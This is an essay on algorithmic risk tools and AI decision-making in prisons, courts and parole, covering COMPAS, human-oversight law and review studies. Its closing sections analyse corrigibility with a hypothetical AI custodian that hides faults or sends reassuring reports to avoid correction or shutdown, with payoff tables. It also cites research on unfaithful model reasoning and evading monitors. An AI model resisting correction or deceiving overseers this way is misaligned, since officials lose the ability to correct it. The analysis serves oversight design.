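Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge told him so, mentioned the assessment among the reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

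Loomis argued that he could not challenge a COMPAS score without knowing how the program calculated it. He and the state disagreed about how it used his sex, and neither could inspect the program to find out. The state thought it compared men with other men, while Loomis thought it might count being male against him.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Eric Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He had been able to check the 21 questions and answers in his COMPAS report, such as how often police had arrested him, and to argue that other evidence contradicted the score. These safeguards protect a defendant against wrong inputs, but they would not have revealed a mistake like PATTERN's. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which used public data to reconstruct parts of the COMPAS formula, suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed.

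The court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether a defendant goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can be supervised safely in the community. Reports containing a score must include warnings that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups, that some studies have raised concerns about racial bias, and that Wisconsin has not validated the tool on its own population. These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but a defendant can't learn from them whether any of these problems affected him.

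Loomis got no new sentencing hearing. The trial judge said later that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted that he had given it little or no weight. The judge may well have been right, since he had also assumed that Loomis was involved in the shooting, but nobody could test his statement. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Written Description, 2017).

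Companies can show their methods to a defendant's experts without publishing them. Wexler reports that the developer of STRmix, a DNA analysis program that competes with a more secretive rival, lets defendants examine its source code under a court's protective order. When a federal judge ordered New York City to hand over its own DNA program's code, experts soon found an undisclosed function likely to help prosecutors. Secrecy also doesn't seem to make these tools much more accurate, since Bliss and colleagues point out that a simple public formula for pretrial risk performs as well as COMPAS.

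### Why a copy is not a second opinion

Prison officials who use an AI custodian might be tempted to automate appeals too, because sending each complaint to a second copy of the model would be quick and cheap.

Suppose that 1,000 prisoners appeal against decisions that really are wrong, and that a reviewer misses 20 per cent of errors. That leaves 200 people with a wrong decision. If a second reviewer also misses 20 per cent, but for unrelated reasons, it will miss only 40 of those 200. Together the two miss 4 per cent:

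0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If the second reviewer is identical to the first, it misses the same 200 people, and the two together still miss 20 per cent. Most real reviewers fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share m of errors, and r measures how closely their misses go together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then:

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, then 12 per cent of errors get past both of them, compared with 4 per cent if their misses were independent.

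A copy of the model that made the original decisions would do even worse, because the 1,000 wrong decisions are the cases that this model gets wrong. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so asking again may catch a random slip, but not a mistake built into the model. A second copy of OxRec, the Dutch probation tool with the swapped formulas, would have confirmed every faulty rating for seven years.

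A second model that hears appeals may repeat the first model's mistakes, even if it comes from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models tended to make especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

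Human reviewers aren't fully independent either. They may come from the same profession and read the same file, and Ewert's grievances went to the service whose tools he was complaining about. But a human reviewer can interview the prisoner, or telephone the officer who has known him for six years. Gathering new evidence makes a review more independent than giving the same file to a new reviewer, because any reviewer, human or machine, will struggle to find an error if the file itself is wrong.

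More reviewers also mean more mistaken objections. If two independent reviewers each wrongly object to 10 per cent of sound decisions, and either can overturn a decision, together they will overturn 19 per cent of sound decisions. In parole cases, that means releasing some people whom the first decision-maker was right to hold. A state might reasonably accept that risk in deciding whether a prisoner may take a college course, but hesitate to accept it in deciding whether to release someone who has killed.

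### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An appeal usually starts from the reasons given. If a language model refuses a man parole and gives the reason that he "shows little insight into his offence", he will collect evidence of insight. That evidence won't help him if the refusal really depended on his postcode. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes what actually produced the answer, and there is good evidence that language models' explanations are often unfaithful.

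In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint at an answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In most cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer.

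Another Anthropic team, led by Jack Lindsey, traced the calculations inside a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. The model got the sum right, but when the researchers asked how, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. That explanation was plausible but did not match the calculation they had traced.

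Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment suggests the same thing can happen in legal decisions. GPT-4o's justifications changed with the judicial philosophy the researchers gave it, but its verdict never did, so the justifications probably didn't produce the verdict.

However, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its steps, the model struggles to conceal what it is doing from a monitor unless researchers give it considerable help. Weighing a thousand-page dossier may be such a task, so a model's written steps could be more informative than the experiments with hints suggest. All these models are now old, and newer ones may explain themselves better. But a prison would have to test its own model's explanations on its own kind of case before letting prisoners rely on them.

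Human reasons can be unfaithful too. Bliss and colleagues observe that people often decide based on stereotypes or bias and construct a justification afterwards. Loomis's judge cited COMPAS at sentencing and later said it had made no difference. He either overstated its importance at sentencing or understated it later, and his own statements are the only evidence we have of which he did.

### Logging, rerunning and auditing

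The best argument for machine decisions is that people can check them in ways that no one can check a judge. A prison can record which file the model read, which version of the model was used and what it produced. A reviewer can then change one fact and run the case again. If a language model had sentenced Loomis, his lawyer could have asked for a hundred runs with the COMPAS score and a hundred without it. In Rodríguez's case, someone could have changed the answer to question 19 and seen the new score in seconds.

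Rerunning the model with details removed also makes its stated reasons less important. If the stated reason for refusing a prisoner is his lack of insight, but the model's answer changes only when a reviewer removes his postcode, the reviewer has found a better ground of appeal than anything in the written decision. The method isn't foolproof, because the name of his school or his mother's address may reveal the same information, but it gives the prisoner a result he can show a judge.

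The consultants and the prison service's researchers separately recalculated the PATTERN ratings of all 130,669 prisoners and got the same results. Nobody could ask a parole board to decide that many old cases again with one mistake removed, and its members would remember some of them anyway.

Reruns depend on conditions that a prison may not meet. Someone has to keep a working copy of the exact model, but companies regularly replace their models and may stop supporting old ones. The records also have to be available to the prisoner's side, not just to the institution he is complaining about. A rerun also can't show that a tool is valid for people like Ewert, because that requires evidence of how such people behaved after release.

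Most importantly, somebody has to act on the result. The PATTERN audit identified 14,170 people whose category would change, and the prison service promised to reassess 1,745. A state that gave a machine custodial authority could require any correction that lowers a prisoner's score to take effect immediately, for him and for everyone else with the same error, unless the prison persuades a court to delay it. Under such a rule, Rodríguez would have had a corrected score in September 2016, four months before his next hearing.

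## Laws that require a human to decide, and whether the human does

An appeal starts only after a decision has gone against someone. Many governments try to intervene earlier by requiring a person to review a machine's output before it takes effect. Researchers have studied these reviewers in several places, and few behaved as lawmakers had expected.

### European Union law

Article 11 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person. The directive covers every authority that carries out criminal penalties, so it applies to prisons and probation services as well as the police.

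Despite the prohibition, Article 11 allows a member state to authorise fully automated decisions by law if it provides appropriate safeguards. The only safeguard the article specifies is a right to obtain human intervention. A parliament could therefore create an AI custodian, as long as prisoners could ask for a person to step in. The article sets no deadline for the intervention and doesn't define what counts as one.

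It is also unclear how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar rule in the general data protection law, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. If courts reasoned the same way about prisons, a risk rating that staff nearly always accept could count as an automated decision even though an officer signs it.

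The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. Wiggin, a British law firm, cites an example from the European Commission's guidance in which a system that relied only on people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status would probably be illegal. But the ban doesn't cover crime prediction in general, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains. A tool that also counts proven convictions, as OxRec does, probably falls outside the ban.

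Such a tool would instead count as high-risk under the Act, as do systems that estimate the risk of reoffending or help judges apply the law to facts. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Developers must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The prison or court that uses the system must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it.

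According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), because it doesn't change the system's purpose. A prison therefore can't avoid the high-risk classification by having a person sign off on the system's decisions.

The ban has applied since February 2025, but the oversight duty, which was due to start in August 2026, is not yet in force. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the systems on this list, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will check compliance. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, or less time if a system's design changes significantly. Someone who began a three-year sentence in December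 2026 could finish it before the prison had to comply for a tool it already uses.

The same regulation weakened a duty on training. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. This seems a poor change for prisons, where a reviewer who doesn't understand a score can do little except accept it.

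The Act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, though prisoners would consider some of these tools just as important. If Michigan's classification system is purely rules-based, as Recidiviz maintains, an identical system in Europe might fall outside the Act. Article 11 would still apply, because it covers any automated processing.

### Rules written for prisons and courts

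The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) deals specifically with AI in prisons and probation. It isn't binding, but it goes further than EU law. Decisions that follow from a risk assessment "should not be automated", and suitable professionals should make them. AI should assist staff without replacing them, and its use should never intentionally cause physical or mental suffering. That last rule would exclude the remote electric shocks that Bagaric and colleagues proposed for home detention.

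The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)XX* (2024), a draft commentary, says that people should at a minimum have a right to human review, whether AI made the decision or only informed it. They should also receive meaningful information about the part AI played and be able to take the matter to a court or another competent authority. The report also warns that human skills may decline when machines take over part of a job. An officer who no longer assesses prisoners independently will find it hard to notice when a machine assesses one badly.

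India's proposed rules are stricter about prediction. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*, published as a draft in June, would forbid courts to use AI risk scores for any purpose, including deciding bail, assessing flight risk and predicting reoffending. No authority could relax the ban. An AI system could advise on a sentence, but a judge would have to evaluate the advice independently and could not blame the system for a bad decision. The rules were still a draft in November, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran.

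The Indian draft has two weaknesses. It covers only courts and tribunals, so a prison could still use a score to decide where to house someone. Officers would also have to check AI output before using it, but the responsible officer could skip the check by recording a reason, and an overworked court might soon record the same reason every time. Still, banning a type of score has the advantage that it doesn't depend on anyone reviewing the score properly.

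### What AI developers allow

Companies that sell language models set their own limits. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits using its models to make determinations in criminal justice, including decisions about parole and sentencing. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including law enforcement, migration and legal matters. It also bans predicting crime solely from someone's profile or personal traits, much as the AI Act does. Google's policy of December 2024 requires human supervision when an automated decision could seriously harm someone's rights in a high-risk field such as law.

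Anthropic's rule is the strictest of the three on parole, though a board could argue that a model which only recommends denying parole has not determined anything. Under OpenAI's rule, a prison could let a model draft every parole decision if someone reviewed each draft.

These policies protect prisoners only as long as the companies keep and enforce them. A company can rewrite its policy without a legislative vote, and a prisoner has no obvious way to enforce it. A prison could also run a model that anyone can download. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence with almost no restrictions on use, and no developer would see what a prison did with its own copy.

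### What a reviewer needs

Most of these rules assume that a human reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes. For that to be realistic, the reviewer needs five things:

1. Time. An officer who reviews 60 cases in a six-hour day has six minutes for each. Reading a 300-page parole dossier at a page a minute takes five hours.
2. Information the machine didn't have. Someone who sees only the score and the form behind it has little basis for disagreeing. A conversation with the prisoner or with wing staff may supply one.
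3. Competence. The reviewer has to know what the score measures, how often it is wrong and for whom.
4. Authority to disagree. The reviewer's decision must stand without permission from a manager who prefers the score.
5. No penalty for disagreeing. If an officer frees someone against a high score and the person reoffends, the officer may lose their job. If the officer follows the score, they can blame it.

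The AI Act covers competence and authority fairly well, and requires "support" for the reviewer, which might include time. But it doesn't expressly protect an officer who disagrees. It normally requires two people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, but has no similar requirement before a prison acts on a high-risk score.

The fifth condition also works in the other direction, because a score can protect officials who want to be lenient. The economist Alex Albright studied bail cases in Kentucky where some judges received a recommendation to release and others, in similar cases, did not. The recommendation made lenient decisions about 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that it gave judges cover if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. On that account, judges were more lenient because they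 were less afraid of the consequences of releasing people, and not necessarily because they had learned anything new about the defendant.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011, a Kentucky law began requiring judges to consider a risk score in every bail case. It also made release without payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants unless the judge gave a reason to depart from it. Megan Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90 per cent of defendants would have been released immediately without paying, but only 29 per cent were at the first bail decision.

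The law changed how judges set bail at first, but releases rose only slightly, and missed court dates and new crimes rose slightly with them. Judges gradually returned to their old habits, and within a few years the share of defendants released before trial was lower than it had been before the law.

Kentucky's judges could depart from the score's recommendation and often did, usually to be harsher. They were elected and, like parole boards, risked blame mainly for the people they released. A state that hopes a score will reduce its jail population can therefore be disappointed even if the score is good, because judges still decide whom to release.

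From the early 2000s, judges across Virginia received a risk score at sentencing. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of the lowest-risk drug and property offenders out of prison, and the score was meant to identify them. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the change, and on either side of the score's cut-off. Defendants with low scores got shorter sentences and those with high scores got longer ones, so judges did pay attention to the scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

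Judges departed from the tool's scores mainly because of age. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges continued to treat youth as a reason for leniency, as they traditionally have. A judge who could predict reoffending perfectly might still think that a 19-year-old deserved another chance, so it would be wrong to count these departures as errors. Human review worked in the sense that judges applied a value the score left out, but doing so also undermined the score's purpose.

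### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Comparisons over time can mix up the effect of a score with that of other changes, such as a rise in crime. Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a randomised trial of a widely used pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment. The judge received the tool's scores and recommendation before deciding on bail in some cases, chosen at random, but not in the others. Their first analysis, published in 2023, covers 1,891 cases.

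Giving the judge the assessment had little overall effect on bail decisions or on defendants' later behavior. Imai and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated risky. The assessment had little effect on racial differences.

Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues later analyzed the trial to see whether the tool improved the judge's decisions about cash bail. They checked how often people released on a promise alone then missed court or committed a crime, and found no significant improvement. Replacing the judge with the tool or a language model would have made the decisions worse, in the tool's case mainly by imposing cash bail on people who didn't need it.

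This is an important exception to the usual finding that formulas beat people. It comes from one county, one tool and an older language model, so it can't settle what a current system would do. But unlike the New York simulations, it comes from a randomised trial in a real court. A state considering giving a machine power over release should run a trial like this first, and Dane County shows that a working court can do it.

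### Catalan prison staff

Judges are used to making up their own minds, whereas prison staff work inside a hierarchy. In Catalonia, staff interview prisoners and enter the answers into RisCanvi, an algorithm that produces a risk level, which staff can then change. The research organisation AlgorithmWatch reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the algorithm in only 3.2 per cent of cases.

A rate of 3.2 per cent means 32 changes in every 1,000 assessments. If the tool put 200 of those 1,000 prisoners at the wrong level, 168 mistakes would remain even if all 32 changes were correct. That could be rubber-stamping, but many of the 168 mistakes might have been impossible to spot, because nobody can know in advance which low-risk prisoner will reoffend. Staff who disagree with a likely result may also adjust their answers on the form before the tool calculates anything, and the 3.2 per cent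 wouldn't include those changes.

A prison service could find out which explanation is right by testing its reviewers, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners are paying attention. It could give staff cases with a known error, such as a prisoner whose file lists someone else's assault, and count how many they catch. It would have to intercept the results before they affected anyone. If staff caught 80 per cent of the errors, a low override rate would suggest that the tool works well, but if they caught 5 per cent, there would be little real human review.

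### The tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had introduced its Risk Classification Assessment across the country by 2013. An officer enters facts such as a person's criminal record, family ties and time in the country. The program scores the person's danger to the public and likelihood of absconding, then recommends detention or release, or leaves the decision to a supervisor. Officers can depart from the recommendation. In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, concluded that the tool took a lot of time and was not effective in determining whom to release.

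In 2018 Reuters reported that ICE had changed the program the previous year so that it could no longer recommend release, even for people it still scored as low on both danger and flight risk.

Civil liberties lawyers who sued ICE in New York obtained figures from the local office. From 2013 to June 2017, the office released about 47 per cent of the people whom the assessment rated a low risk to public safety, but from June 2017 to September 2019 it released about 3 per cent. In March 2020 a federal judge, Alvin Hellerstein, found that the office was probably operating an unlawful policy of detaining almost everyone and ordered it to assess people individually.

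The software change alone probably didn't cause this drop. A new president had ordered much stricter immigration enforcement in January 2017, and officers may have detained nearly everyone because their superiors wanted them to. In that case, the program was adjusted to match an existing policy. But the change made the policy easier to carry out, because an officer who wanted to release a harmless person no longer had a recommendation to cite.

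This is the clearest example of how rules that only require a human to decide can fail. ICE officers kept the formal power to release people throughout, and a human signed each decision, yet the office went from releasing nearly half of low-risk people to releasing one in 33. The office would still have complied with a law that required only a human signature.

It is unclear how ICE configures the tool today, but the tool's recommendations matter less than they did. In July 2025 the agency told its staff to treat people who had entered the country without inspection as ineligible for bond hearings, however long they had lived there. By early 2026, federal appeals courts had disagreed on whether the law allows this. Where the policy applies, people are detained because of how they entered the country, and a low score does little to help them.

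### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies from around the world. His argument has three steps:

1. People are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. They follow bad recommendations, reject good ones and can't reliably tell which is which.
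2. Requiring oversight therefore does little to correct a faulty tool.
3. The requirement still reassures legislators, judges and the public, so governments adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to defend on their merits.

*State v. Loomis* supports the third step. Wisconsin's highest court allowed the use of a secret formula at sentencing partly because the judge remained free to disagree with it. But neither the judge nor Loomis could inspect the formula, so it is hard to see how the judge could have known when to disagree. Green adds that oversight rules let the agency that bought a tool and the company that built it blame its failures on the officer who was supposed to catch them.

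Green wants to put the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for one and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Under this rule, Catalonia would have needed something like the planted-error test before RisCanvi affected any prisoner.

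The first step of Green's argument is a little too pessimistic, since Virginia's judges had a good reason to disagree with the score about young people. The third is difficult to test, because nobody knows which tools governments would have rejected if they could not have promised human oversight. Louisiana's legislature made a score an automatic bar without any such promise. Abolishing oversight rules would therefore not get rid of bad tools, and some prisoners would lose the only person who could help them. But Green is right that a promise of human review should carry no weight until somebody has tested the reviewers.

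### When overrides bring bias back

Some researchers worry instead that people override good tools too often. A judge who can depart from a score can do so out of prejudice, and the result still looks objective because a score was used.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges in a large American city who often overrode an algorithm. About 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm and were fairer. Compared with the other judges, they seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less strongly to dramatic recent events.

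These results are hard to reconcile with those from Dane County, where the judge outperformed the tool. The two studies covered different tools and courts and used different methods, and if one judge in ten can outperform a tool, a study of a single small court could easily have included one. A state can't tell from either study how its own officials would do. But it could track each official's overrides over several years and let only those who override well continue to do so, though it could measure an official's skill at spotting harmless prisoners only if the official had already released some of them.

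Studies have also found direct evidence of bias in how judges use risk assessments. In earlier work on Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was black. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a fictional case to sentence, varying whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the file included a risk assessment. The risk information was the same for both defendants, but including it lowered the chance of a custodial sentence for the affluent one from about 60 per cent to 44 and raised it for the poor one from about 46 per cent to 61.

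Scores can also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Yiling Chen (2021) asked 2,140 laypeople to make pretrial and loan decisions in an online experiment. In the pretrial cases, seeing a risk assessment made participants give more weight to risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent. The effect is small and the participants weren't judges, but it should concern anyone who relies on human review to preserve mercy, because a reviewer who has just read a risk score may think less about other considerations, such as a prisoner's dying mother.

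The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from outside criminal justice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computer score for each family and decide whether to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) discovered that a software fault had made some of the scores wrong, and that workers were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that decisions based on the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 per cent between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers reduced it to 9 per cent.

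The Allegheny workers had information that the program lacked, and the authority to use it. Prison staff who know a prisoner well may be in a similar position, unlike a bail judge who decides in a few minutes by telephone. But even well-informed officials tend to err on the side of restriction. Thomas Cohen and colleagues (2016) found that when American federal probation officers overrode a risk level, they almost always raised it, and that these changes made the predictions less accurate.

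A prison service could counter that tendency by making it harder to override a prisoner's risk level upward than downward. One officer could lower the level alone after recording a reason. Raising it would require a second officer to assess the prisoner before learning the first officer's decision.

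## Corrigibility, and who may correct an AI custodian

Requiring a second officer to approve a stricter security level helps only if the software acts on what the officers decide. An AI custodian can act without their approval, so they can control it only if it lets them step in.

Researchers call this property corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four requirements for it:

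1. The system tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive the people in charge of it.
3. It repairs safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates other systems.

For instance, a custodian that handed its night-time monitoring to a second program would fail the fourth requirement if officers couldn't override that program. Nayebi (2026) still starts from the 2015 conditions. But Soares and colleagues assume that a system's programmers will be the ones correcting it. In a prison, several bodies could claim the right to correct the custodian, and the programmers have one of the weakest claims.

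### Fewer recorded incidents

Officials will probably have to correct an AI custodian eventually because they gave it a bad target. Suppose a prison tells one to minimise recorded incidents on a wing where 20 prisoners share a common room for eight hours a day. Twenty people make 190 pairs, and any pair might fight. If the custodian lets them out in two groups of ten, for four hours each, each group contains only 45 pairs, and the total time that pairs spend together falls by 76 per cent. If it lets them out one at a time, each prisoner gets 24 minutes a day and nobody can fight. The prison would record fewer incidents than ever, but unless somebody came to talk to the prisoners, they would all be in solitary confinement as the Nelson Mandela Rules define it.

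The word "recorded" allows other ways to meet the target, such as logging a beating as horseplay. The target would also leave out any harm that the prison didn't count as an incident. In New York City's jails, Fatos Kaba and colleagues (2014) found that the 7.3 per cent of admissions that included solitary confinement accounted for 53.3 per cent of acts of self-harm. Some of those people were probably already at greater risk before solitary confinement, but a prison that counted only assaults would miss all of these acts.

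Real prison targets have gaps too. The official rating of a prison in England and Wales combines 34 measures, but mistaken releases carry a weight of 0 per cent, according to the *Independent Review into Releases in Error* (2026) by Lynne Owens, a former head of Britain's National Crime Agency. An AI custodian trained to maximise that rating would not be penalised for releasing people by mistake.

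Britain's Ministry of Justice also plans an AI tool that predicts violence from facts such as a prisoner's age and past incidents, so that officers can intervene or move people before a fight. An officer can see that a frightened 19-year-old needs to move to another wing, rather than be isolated in an empty one. An AI custodian judged only on incidents would have no reason to prefer that move, because isolation would also prevent a fight.

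A prison could improve the target by counting hours out of cell, visits and courses as well, and by having outside inspectors do the counting. It could also forbid isolation beyond the legal limit, whatever the score. But its managers won't foresee every way of meeting a target, so they need to be able to change it once they see what the custodian does.

### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to resist

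Suppose the governor notices the 24 minutes and tries to give the custodian a new target that rewards time out of cell, which will lead to more fights. If the custodian still ranks its options by the old target, preventing the change, perhaps by sending the governor a reassuring report, scores higher than allowing it. The custodian doesn't need a survival instinct or any dislike of the governor to rank them this way. Soares and colleagues add that the same is true of a system intelligent enough to work out that its designers meant something else, because its choices still depend on the goal it has.

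An obvious remedy is to reward the system for shutting down when told to, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Say the custodian expects 100 points if it keeps running, and there is an even chance that the governor, who suspects a fault, will switch it off. It could hide the fault, which would cut that chance to 10 per cent, or cause trouble on the wing, which would raise it to 90 per cent. Either would cost it 5 of the 100 points. Its expected scores are:

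| Reward for shutting down | Do neither | Hide the fault | Cause trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

The custodian does best by hiding the fault if the reward for being switched off is small, and by provoking the governor into switching it off if the reward is large. Doing neither is best only if the reward is between about 89 and 101 points, close to what the custodian would earn by carrying on. Even at 100 points, it would have no reason to give up even one point to repair a broken off switch.

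Penalizing deception doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives a capable system a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They knew of no design that met all their conditions.

This argument concerns systems that plan ahead to maximise a fixed score. It doesn't apply to Burgess's table, which can't resist correction, and it isn't clear how well it fits language models. These models generally accept correction in ordinary use, but researchers have caught some evading it in tests, for example when correction would have stopped them from finishing a task. The results vary with the model and the wording of its instructions, so a prison would have to test the system it meant to use in its own setting, and again after every update.

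### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the system uncertain about what people want. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or stop it.

Suppose the robot is a custodian deciding whether to hold a man awaiting trial for another month. There is a 60 per cent chance that he would threaten a witness if released, in which case holding him is worth +4. There is a 40 per cent chance that he would go quietly back to work. Holding him would then cost him his job and his flat for nothing, which counts as −10. Releasing him counts as 0. If the custodian holds him without asking anyone, the expected value is:

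0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1.6

Releasing him would be better than that. But if the custodian refers the case to a reviewer who always knows which kind of man he is, the reviewer will approve detention only if it is useful, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The custodian therefore serves its own goal best by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and that it gains if it is unsure whether its plan is good or bad.

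Real reviewers make mistakes, and deferring to one who gets a share e of each kind of case wrong is worth 2.4 − 6.4e. This formula doesn't apply to the last reviewer in the table, who makes only one kind of mistake.

| Reviewer | Value of deferring |
|---|---|
| Never wrong | 2.4 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 1.12 |
| Wrong 37.5% of the time | 0 |
| Always approves detention | −1.6 |

If the reviewer is wrong 37.5 per cent of the time, the custodian would do just as well to release the man without asking. A reviewer who always approves detention is no better than no reviewer, and the officers in ICE's New York office came close to always approving it after June 2017.

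A reviewer's overall error rate can be misleading. A hypothetical reviewer never frees a man who would threaten a witness, but approves 60 per cent of the pointless detentions. This reviewer is wrong in only 24 per cent of cases, yet deferring to them is worth exactly 0, because all their mistakes are approvals of pointless detentions, the more harmful kind of error. Fear of blame pushes parole boards and elected judges towards the same mistake.

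The custodian's confidence also matters. If it were 90 per cent sure that the man would threaten a witness, it would do better to bypass any reviewer who was wrong more than about 22 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, the limit falls to about 2.5 per cent. Bypassing people is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a custodian can be very confident and wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that, for any pattern of beliefs and human error, the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In a prison, someone other than the custodian should estimate them.

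So it matters a great deal who does the correcting, and a prison can use the game to compare possible reviewers. But the game does not justify obeying a court. A jailer who thinks judges are wrong 40 per cent of the time must still release a prisoner when a judge orders it, because the judge's authority comes from the law, not from a record of being right. A custodian that obeyed only the judges it considered accurate would be putting its own judgment above the authority of every judge.

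### Who outranks whom

At least five parties could claim the right to correct a custodian. For decisions about one person's custody, they should probably rank as follows:

| Rank | Party | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Court | Order release or continued detention | Ignore the law it applies |
| 2 | Legislature | Change the rules for everyone | Order the detention of a named person |
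| 3 | Prison authority | Set daily conditions, suspend the system | Hold anyone without legal authority |
| 4 | Developer | Repair faults, stop a faulty system | Decide anyone's level or release |
| 5 | Prisoner | Correct facts, call for help, demand a check | Decide the outcome |

The legislature ranks second, even though its laws bind the court, because it governs through general rules. If it could order a particular person's detention, it wouldn't need trials. The developer has more practical power than anyone else on the list, because an update could change decisions in every prison overnight. It ranks low because nobody elected or appointed it to decide who stays locked up, so the prison authority should have to approve any update that affects prisoners. The prisoner comes last because he can't judge his own case, but his right to challenge a decision is worth little unless the custodian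 has to act on the result.

Suppose a court orders a man's release, but the prison tells the AI custodian to hold him. The custodian keeps him if the prison has a valid warrant from another court in a separate case, but releases him if the governor merely thinks he is dangerous. The governor can ask a judge to suspend the release order.

The custodian also has to make sure that the order is genuine and that it applies to the person in custody. In 2013, a Florida prison released two murderers after receiving forged court papers that purported to shorten their life sentences. Owens describes an English case in which a father and son with the same name were defendants under the same case number. The court granted the son bail, but prison staff missed the date of birth on the form and released the father, who had been sentenced for robbery and burglary. He was at large for five days.

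While someone checks a court order, a prisoner whom the court may have freed stays in his cell. The check therefore needs a short deadline, after which he is released unless a judge has confirmed that he should stay. Such a deadline is practicable, because urgent questions about warrants can be answered at scale. In December 2025 England and Wales set up a unit with court experts to answer them for prisons, and by mid-April it had dealt with more than 1,000 of them, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Releases in error* (2026).

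### Release dates in Arizona

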